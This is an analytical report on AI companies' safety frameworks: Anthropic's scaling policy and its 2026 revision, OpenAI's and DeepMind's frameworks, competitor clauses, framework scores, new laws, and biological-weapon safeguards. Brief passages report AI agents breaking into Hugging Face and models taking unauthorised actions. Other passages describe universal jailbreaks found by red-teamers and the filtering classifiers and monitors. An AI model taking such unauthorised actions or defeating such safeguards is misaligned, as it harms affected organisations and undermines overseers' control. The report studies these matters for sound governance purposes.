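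If a test was triggered before the security was ready, Anthropic would stop training. It could resume once the safeguards were in place, or if it found that the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one. If it found that a model had already passed the danger level, it would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic ruled out giving a model a lower safety level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since that would start a "race to the bottom". It therefore could not justify weaker precautions by arguing that someone else would build the model anyway. But Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe with its own AI. Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term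 Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic's policy was substantive on ASL-3 but much less complete on higher levels. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, and promised only to do so before it trained its first ASL-3 model.

### METR's idea and Anthropic's hopes for it

Before Anthropic published its policy, Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, had been developing the idea of responsible scaling policies with the centre's evaluation team, ARC Evals. The team tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that inspired its own. ARC Evals published a general explanation of these policies a week later.

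Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy partly because it wanted every frontier developer to adopt a similar one, according to *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government. It hoped the policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers, third party nonprofit organizations, and other companies", and thought it might start a race to the top if it became a standard among leading developers. A company that cannot train its next model until its security is good enough has a commercial reason to improve its security quickly.

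Amodei promoted responsible scaling policies on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, he advised other companies on how to write one. He had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on Anthropic's policy for three months, and a co-founder had spent half of theirs. He also called such policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

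### The frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI released its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. The framework graded four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model was "high" on weapons, for instance, if it gave someone who had taken an introductory biology course meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI graded each model before and after adding safeguards, and the grade after safeguards determined whether it could release the model or continue developing it.

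Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed with its own framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to help cause severe harm. They thought existing models could not pose such risks, and aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
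|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Misuse, including for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for hacking; models that operate and copy themselves | The same weapons; hacking; persuasion; autonomy; a search for unknown risks | Biosecurity; hacking; autonomy; AI that speeds up AI research |
| Thresholds | One safety level for the whole model, defined up to ASL-3 | Four grades for each risk | Seven capability levels across the four areas |
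| Testing | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold increase in effective compute, and after major breakthroughs | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of further training |
| Required action | Pause training until security is ready; delay release until expert testers fail | Release only at "medium" or below after safeguards; develop further only at "high" or below | Apply a plan of security and release safeguards, weighing benefits against risks |
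| Who decides | The board approves changes; a designated officer oversees compliance | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from a safety group; the board can reverse decisions | The announcement names nobody |

OpenAI's and DeepMind's later policies kept Anthropic's basic design. Each company set capability thresholds, tested for them periodically, and planned stronger security and deployment safeguards. METR compared the three policies in August 2024 and found that all of them included conditions for halting development. Like Anthropic, OpenAI used "hundreds of billions of dollars" of damage to define a catastrophe. DeepMind also planned a sixfold safety margin like Anthropic's, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

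OpenAI made some rules stricter than Anthropic's and others looser. It planned to test models twice as often as Anthropic as training scaled up, added persuasion to the risks it tested for, and promised independent audits of its test results. But it committed to stopping development only if a model would still be "critical" after safeguards, while Anthropic would stop training at ASL-3, a level closer to OpenAI's "high", if its security was not ready. OpenAI also promised better security at "high" but did not make further training conditional on it. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, another forum essay, pointed out that OpenAI had offered only illustrative tests and had not yet launched its scorecard, the sample version of which showed "X%" in place of results.

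DeepMind's framework added AI research as a separate risk area, because a model that is good at it might help others build dangerous models or accelerate progress beyond anyone's control. The framework's main weakness was that it listed safeguards without assigning them to particular capability thresholds, so readers could not tell what DeepMind would do when a model reached one.

### The Seoul commitments and the count since then

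In May 2024, days after DeepMind's announcement, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Most of the new frameworks appeared around the Paris deadline. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that DeepMind updated its own the week before the summit.

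METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Three had frameworks before Seoul, so nine of the other seventeen signatories had kept the promise to publish. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes the same twelve and notes that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. The other six signatories, including three Chinese developers, had published nothing comparable.

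The twelve documents differ. All of them describe safeguards on release, accountability for the policy and a way of updating it. Only nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development. Cohere's list of risks includes insecure computer code and discriminatory outputs, which are real problems but far less severe than the catastrophes Anthropic had in mind. If capability thresholds are the essential feature of such a policy, nine companies, including Anthropic, had adopted one by the end of 2025.

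### How much Anthropic's example mattered

Amodei's claim that the other companies soon followed Anthropic fits OpenAI and, more loosely, DeepMind, which took eight months. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their frameworks only after signing the Seoul commitments. Anthropic recalled in 2026 that it had hoped for voluntary standards and legislation. Both have come about to some extent, though other people were also working towards them.

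METR has a strong claim to the credit. When OpenAI acknowledged "Responsible Scaling Policies" in its framework, it linked to METR's explanation, not to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* again credited METR with introducing the idea. METR also knew both companies well, since it had tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy themselves and had worked with Anthropic on similar tests. But OpenAI may have preferred to credit a non-profit over a competitor, so its silence about Anthropic doesn't prove that Anthropic had no influence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and a British government paper.

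The British government also put pressure on developers. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine subjects the policies were to cover, starting with "responsible capability scaling". Companies were to state in advance which risks they would monitor and how dangerous a model would have to be before they slowed or paused their work. DeepMind later used the government's term to describe its own approach, and published its framework the week before the Seoul summit. *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* suggests that the company may have rushed it out for the summit.

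The British request was a common cause, but it was probably not independent of Anthropic. Amodei's three months of drafting must have begun before September, so Donelan's request can't have prompted Anthropic's work. The government's term also closely resembles the one METR and Anthropic used. In October, the UK Government's announcement of the responses, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, described capability scaling as something several companies were already putting into action.

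OpenAI had also begun similar work before Anthropic published its policy. In an update for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft that had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. The board had already reviewed GPT-4, which came out six months before Anthropic's policy. But it considered only whether to release a model, not whether to train one. OpenAI later added limits on development, which resemble Anthropic's promise to pause training.

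In the same update, OpenAI explained that it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's abilities can jump without any increase in scale. This explanation suggests that METR's and Anthropic's work influenced OpenAI, whose staff had evidently read it and were deciding what to change. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* called the planned document a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", so the company was still settling on a name of its own.

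OpenAI would probably have published some kind of testing policy without Anthropic, so *q*₀ in the first-mover reply's arithmetic was already fairly high for such a policy. It was lower for a policy with explicit limits on further development, and Anthropic's example probably made the most difference there. For the nine companies that published after Seoul, the summit was the immediate cause. How much credit Anthropic deserves for those policies depends on whether governments would have asked for frameworks if no leading developer had written one. Any estimate is a guess, because nobody has published interviews with the people who drafted these documents like the ones Shevlane published on GPT-2.

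### From voluntary policy to legal duty

By 2025 lawmakers were turning the frameworks into obligations. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to METR, signatories must define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic had similarly promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Both rules are meant to ensure that a developer always defines the next threshold before its models reach it.

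California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The duty to comply is the important addition, because a company that ignored its own voluntary policy risked only embarrassment, whereas California can now seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also applies to developers that did not sign the Seoul commitments.

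New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes a similar duty to publish. It also requires developers to report a serious safety incident to the state within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

OpenAI responded to the Californian and European rules with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it keeps alongside the voluntary Preparedness Framework. Unlike the voluntary framework, the legal one covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's original definition of catastrophe. It also covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the European code. OpenAI had included persuasion in its 2023 voluntary framework but stopped tracking it in the second version, so the European rules brought the subject back. OpenAI still describes its approach to that risk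 as exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

California's law leaves the most important choices to the developer. It requires developers to explain how they define their thresholds, but doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be to cross one or require them to stop training when a model does. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because one that has promised to pause must now do so or formally change its policy, while one that has promised only to consider further measures can comply by considering them.

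## Whether the copied safety frameworks bind their authors

A company can publish a safety framework and still be free to do whatever it would have done without one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what each company committed to in all twelve published frameworks. The researchers work for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median score was 18 per cent.

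### Scores for the twelve frameworks

The researchers took 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A framework scored zero on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores.

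OpenAI scored 33 per cent, just behind Anthropic. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18, xAI and NVIDIA 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The researchers concede that their standard is aspirational, since the older industries had decades to develop their methods. The low scores therefore don't prove that AI companies are unusually careless.

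It is more telling to compare the frameworks with what other AI companies had already promised. The researchers calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. For example, if one company scored 90 and 10 on two criteria and another scored 10 and 50, they would average 50 and 30, but a company that copied the better provision for each criterion would average 70. With the actual frameworks, this composite scored 54 per cent, three times the median company's score.

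| Area | Median | Best single company | Composite of best provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

If a race to the top worked well, companies would copy one another's best provisions and the median would move towards the composite. The gap between them is widest in governance, where a company could copy a rival without any new science. Rivals copied the general design of Anthropic's policy but mostly left out the people meant to enforce it. Anthropic has an executive responsible for carrying out its policy, but eight of the twelve companies scored zero for such a post. Ten scored zero for an oversight body outside the board like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit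 Trust.

Rivals copied some procedures. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards before the company decides on a release. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that these reports parallel Anthropic's. This acknowledgment is better evidence of influence than the order in which the two companies published their policies.

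Companies also scored very low on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and nine of the twelve made no commitment to do so. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6 per cent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. All twelve scored zero on whether they promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

### What a score can show about conduct

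These scores measure only what a company has written, which can differ greatly from what it does. xAI scored 75 per cent for its promises to disclose risks and had committed to sharing its test results. But in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. Grok 4 also exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI published the final framework in August without those thresholds.

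The scores may also understate a company's precautions, since it may take some that it never publishes. The scores don't measure quality either. A company can earn marks for setting a capability threshold that is too high to catch anything, or for hiring an incompetent auditor. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models. Companies further from the frontier may make ambitious promises more readily because they are less likely to have to keep them. SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses, because it helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

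Raters who look beyond the frameworks rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and reports on models, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators and covers much more than frameworks, also places DeepMind above Meta. SaferAI scores Meta slightly higher because Meta explains in more detail how it thinks a catastrophe could happen and how it would monitor a model after release. SaferAI's scores are useful for comparing what companies have promised, but they are a poor guide to which company is safer.

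### Thresholds, exceptions and amendments

A few clauses largely determine whether a framework could stop a company from doing something it wanted to do. A company can most easily avoid being bound if the thresholds are vague. Google DeepMind's second framework described a dangerous level of AI research ability as substantially accelerating progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Its third framework makes the comparison with "historical rates" and omits the example. An outsider could have argued that a model had doubled the 2020–2024 rate, but it is much harder to show that an acceleration is "substantial".

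Precise wording in a safety framework doesn't solve the problem if nobody can measure the ability it describes. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial with human participants, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models had also become available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt, but a company under more commercial pressure could use the same ambiguity as a reason to delay them.

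At OpenAI, a safety group recommends whether to accept a risk, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and the board can reverse their decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision. Most frameworks explain this procedure fairly well, and ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for it, but seven scored zero for internal audit. In most companies, then, executives whose company would lose revenue from a delay can also decide that no delay is necessary, and nobody independent is assigned to check their reasoning.

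Companies can also change the rules. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. For example, it had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but the revision said only that it might. Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards. It stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger was many outsiders getting past its filters. This may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

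OpenAI's strongest clause has a similar weakness. If a model reaches the "critical" level, OpenAI must halt its development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it must then put in place. In 2025 OpenAI had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the critical level for hacking. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was therefore setting the standard for critical models while it had a model to develop and sell that might be critical.

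Legislation limits this freedom only slightly. What counts as a violation of California's law remains unclear, and developers may revise the documents it requires them to publish. OpenAI expects to keep updating its Frontier Governance Framework as models and regulations develop.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI added one in April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk". OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area" if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a "high" or "critical" system without comparable safeguards.

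OpenAI attached three conditions to this. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" while sharing information to support that claim. But OpenAI's safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that routine judgement, so a rival's carelessness could influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

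Anthropic adopted its clause before OpenAI did, and Anthropic's was broader. Its original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency. According to GovAI, the second version, in effect from October 2024, covered any case in which another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act, but it did not promise to stay safer than the rival.

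Meta's threshold includes a comparison with rivals, since it applies to a model that "would uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta has described. If a rival's model already enables the attack, Meta's model doesn't reach the threshold, so Meta needs no exception. Stelling and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's third framework, from September 2025, lets the company justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. The previous version had no such provision.

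In an invented example, two companies, Cedar and Elm, each promise that their filters will block 99 per cent of requests for help with a certain weapon. If an attacker makes 20 attempts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Cedar's promise has a clause like Anthropic's from 2024, and Elm's has one like OpenAI's. These two clauses could release both companies from their promises in turn.

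| Event | Cedar blocks | Elm blocks | Chance that one of 20 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies keep their promises | 99% | 99% | 18% at either company |
| Elm releases a model, and Cedar's tests find that its filter is weaker than Elm reported | 99% | 95% | 64% at Elm |
| Cedar decides that Elm lacks equivalent safeguards and relaxes its own filter, which customers disliked | 90% | 95% | 88% at Cedar |
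| Elm announces that it will relax its filter but remain stricter than Cedar | 90% | 91% | 85% at Elm |

In the last step, Elm can argue that it adds very little risk because attackers already succeed 88 per cent of the time at Cedar. Both companies have complied with their frameworks. The decline began with a disagreement over a test, which is plausible when developers measure dangerous abilities in different ways.

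If Cedar had also promised to remain more protective than its rival, it could not have gone below 95 per cent. OpenAI's condition is therefore valuable, and it would be more valuable if all the companies adopted it. But it works only if safeguards can be compared. One company may filter answers while another checks its customers' identities, and each could sincerely believe that its own safeguards are stricter.

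There is a reasonable case for competitor clauses, since withholding a dangerous ability prevents little harm if it is already easy to get. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Still, a company that adopts such a clause accepts the "someone else will build it" argument in advance and tells every rival that its restraint may end when theirs does.

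### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum about military use. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a source familiar with the matter who said the timing was unrelated to the Pentagon dispute.

Until then, Anthropic had promised to stop training or delay a release if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate most AI research, every developer should make a strong case that even a state could not steal a model or use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of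 its AI development, and publish its findings, but it does not guarantee that it will meet that standard.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, ambiguous tests had made it hard to persuade others that a threshold mattered. Second, the US government had turned from safety rules towards competitiveness. Third, one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for more capable models. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

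Another reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring enormous costs or a halt. An honest assessment is easier to publish if it doesn't automatically stop the company's business. Under the new policy, Anthropic must report on its models' risks every three to six months and acknowledge when it considers a risk high, even if rivals pose the same risk. If comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

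Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains two conditional promises to delay, both for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

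Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could support a race to the top. It gives a rival reason to expect that Anthropic would respond to greater caution with caution of its own, and so to believe that *q*₁ in the first-mover reply's arithmetic is high. But the promise holds only if there is evidence that all the competitors are careful, so a single careless one cancels it. Anthropic has also promised to adopt a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar. This promise does not depend on the other competitors, but Anthropic has not promised to delay anything for such a safeguard.

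### The case for and against the change

GovAI's reviewers were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but in the company's view it would then have lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and then used its competitor clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone, which they thought was the most honest choice.

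They also described what was lost. A company that had promised to pause and then released a dangerous model would have faced intense public criticism and perhaps government intervention. An actual pause would have been a credible warning, because people would have known how much the company was giving up. A report in which the company calls the risks unacceptable but defends the release will alarm people less. Since Anthropic now says that only collective action can solve the problem, the reviewers thought it should push harder for regulation.

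Another complaint was about how Anthropic had described the promise. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepted that early proposals for such policies had openly included escape clauses. But the commenter wrote that in several years of conversations, Anthropic employees had not presented the commitment as depending on what other companies did. Outsiders who believed the promise was firm probably gave Anthropic more credit than the text justified. Rivals who believed it would also have misjudged what a leading company was willing to give up.

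Anthropic's argument about collective action is sound, but the company could have made it in 2023. It knew then that rivals might continue without it, and it still ruled out lowering its safety levels to match theirs. By 2026 it had a clearer idea of what the higher levels would require. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew its promise before the promise had forced it to stop.

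Rivals had mostly loosened their frameworks before Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy. OpenAI had added its competitor clause ten months earlier, xAI had rewritten its framework six months earlier, and DeepMind had made its changes in September. None of these companies is known to have cited Anthropic's new policy as a reason for loosening its own. For a few months, OpenAI's written commitment to halt development at a critical level was firmer than any commitment Anthropic still made.

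But Anthropic's broad competitor clause came before all of theirs. OpenAI had evidently studied the version that contained it, since it credited that version for its reports. This suggests that Anthropic's example spread an exception as well as a restraint. The exception could also have come from another source, since the early proposal quoted on LessWrong contained a similar one and METR had published suggested wording for one. OpenAI also added conditions that Anthropic's clause did not have.

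### Which way the revisions went

People who helped develop these policies answer such criticism by saying that nobody should have expected the first commitments to last. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that a precaution can influence policy if companies widely practise it or publicly support it, even without an ironclad promise. If governments became willing to act, they could treat the companies' practices as a minimum. Otherwise, the voluntary practices might be the best available.

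Some revisions fit this defence well. Anthropic found that teams testing its models every three months were rushing through tests instead of improving them, so in October 2024 it changed the interval to six months. In the same revision, it dropped its fixed safety margin, because the science could not support such a precise number, and added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research. In 2025 OpenAI began to require safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's wishes inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, called the new version "clearly better" but complained that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

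Several promises about what a company must do at a threshold became looser, however. If the companies had revised their frameworks only because they had learned more, some promises should have become stricter and more exact as the dangers came closer. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. OpenAI's second framework left out the team that the first had included to look for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, arguing that the problem needed a society-wide response. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* replied that this did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part.

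Companies have been more willing to promise disclosure. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to regular risk reports, given its Trust the power to demand an outside review, and required itself to disclose when it has removed material from a public report. But since July it may limit the complete reports to 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read them. Lawmakers, too, have mostly adopted the disclosure parts of the frameworks. Publishing a policy has gone from a voluntary practice to a legal minimum, as hoped, but pausing when the policy's conditions are unmet has not.

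If a company explains why it changed its safety framework, outsiders can at least judge whether it learned something or gave in to pressure. Anthropic published a long explanation of its changes in 2026. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new versions of xAI's and DeepMind's frameworks and found commitments that had been weakened without a clear justification. They suggested that every company publish a list of changes with the reason for each.

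The clearest tightening followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, although this needs about 20 per cent more computing power, The Next Web reported. Anthropic paused some training that summer after discovering that its own models had taken unauthorised actions (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026), even though its policy no longer required it to pause.

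## Safeguards against biological weapons misuse after May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with safeguards that no earlier Claude model had. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, that doubt was enough to require ASL-3, the third safety level. Within about ten weeks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced similar precautions for their own models.

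### What the third safety level required

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not decided whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold, and said it might remove the new protections if further tests were reassuring. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the ordinary ASL-2 rules (Anthropic). Anthropic put the new safeguards only on the model its tests had flagged, which is good evidence that the framework affected what it shipped.

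The most visible safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of information. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop the long series of exchanges a weapon-maker would need, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up. It worried most about universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that reliably defeat all its protections. Anthropic also checked conversations afterwards, paid outside researchers to report weaknesses, and exempted vetted organisations with a legitimate need from some of the blocking.

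ASL-3 also required stronger protection of the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any filters. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* mentions more than 100 security controls. For example, an employee who wants access to the weights needs a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes files as large as the weights harder to steal unnoticed. About 5.2 per cent of its staff worked on security, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range that the standard had anticipated.

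The standard did not cover the most capable state hackers, and a revision that month also excluded sophisticated insiders. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, criticised the company for weakening its promises around the launch.

### OpenAI's first "High" rating in biology

OpenAI had begun preparing before Anthropic acted. In February 2025, the *Deep Research System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) warned that OpenAI's models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. On 16 April, OpenAI (2025) released two models, o3 and o4-mini, with a monitor that could block dangerous answers about biology and chemistry. Expert testers had spent about a thousand hours producing 309 unsafe conversations, and OpenAI calculated that the monitor would have blocked all but four. Because the calculation used recorded conversations,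 it did not test what attackers would try after being blocked. OpenAI rated both models below "High", the level at which its framework required such safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) predicted that the company's coming models would reach "High". A month later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code to complete a task. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as "High" in biology and chemistry.

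Like Anthropic, OpenAI adopted safeguards without proof that they were needed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had been close to this capability and that several small improvements could together be enough to reach it.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. It did no better than o3 on hard virology problems. Seven other experts thought the agent would be most useful to people who already had laboratory experience, and found that its mistakes could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

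OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added two automatic checks. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model assesses whether the answer is safe to show. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with biological weapons.

The company's test results give a rough idea of how these layers combine. On difficult prompts from specialists, the agent by itself gave an unsafe answer 12.1 per cent of the time. The classifier recognised 96 per cent of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8 per cent of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard test set. If those rates applied to the same conversations and each layer failed independently, the share of unsafe answers reaching the user would be

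0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024,

or about one in forty. The assumption of independence is generous, because a universal jailbreak can defeat several layers at once. That explains why both companies put so much effort into finding them.

Outsiders tested these safeguards fairly thoroughly. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched them. Its American counterpart also had early access. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses, but concluded that it resisted misuse better than comparable models.

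OpenAI also had novices without a biology background take quizzes on making two biological agents. Average scores were 50.5 per cent on one quiz and 36.9 per cent on the other with ChatGPT agent and its safeguards, compared with 44.7 and 37.8 per cent with search engines and other ordinary resources. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large benefit and found none, but a smaller benefit remains possible.

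Outsiders have a much harder time checking how well OpenAI protects its weights. A critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, said that OpenAI had not disclosed whether it met its own security standard for "High" models, and that the standard was so vague that such a claim was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". OpenAI also gave a "High" rating to the reasoning version of its next main model (OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*).

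### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind published its finding on 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI's. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning, had reached an "alert threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind sets this threshold below the level it considers dangerous to give itself time to respond. Deep Think often gave more detailed answers than earlier models and could help with some stages of some attacks. The company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the dangerous level.

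In the meantime, the company added measures to block dangerous answers, monitored use for serious abuse, restricted abusive accounts and tested whether the safeguards worked. Its protection of the model weights already met the standard its framework set for the dangerous level, so it didn't have to improve security in response to the finding.

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) put the new Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold, even though it beat Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology questions and did about as well on virology. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in the meantime. Under the old definition, a model reached the dangerous level if it could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties by helping with scientific procedures. The new definition is based on how much additional harm to expect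 in particular scenarios. After more analysis, the company also concluded that Deep Think had never reached the dangerous level.

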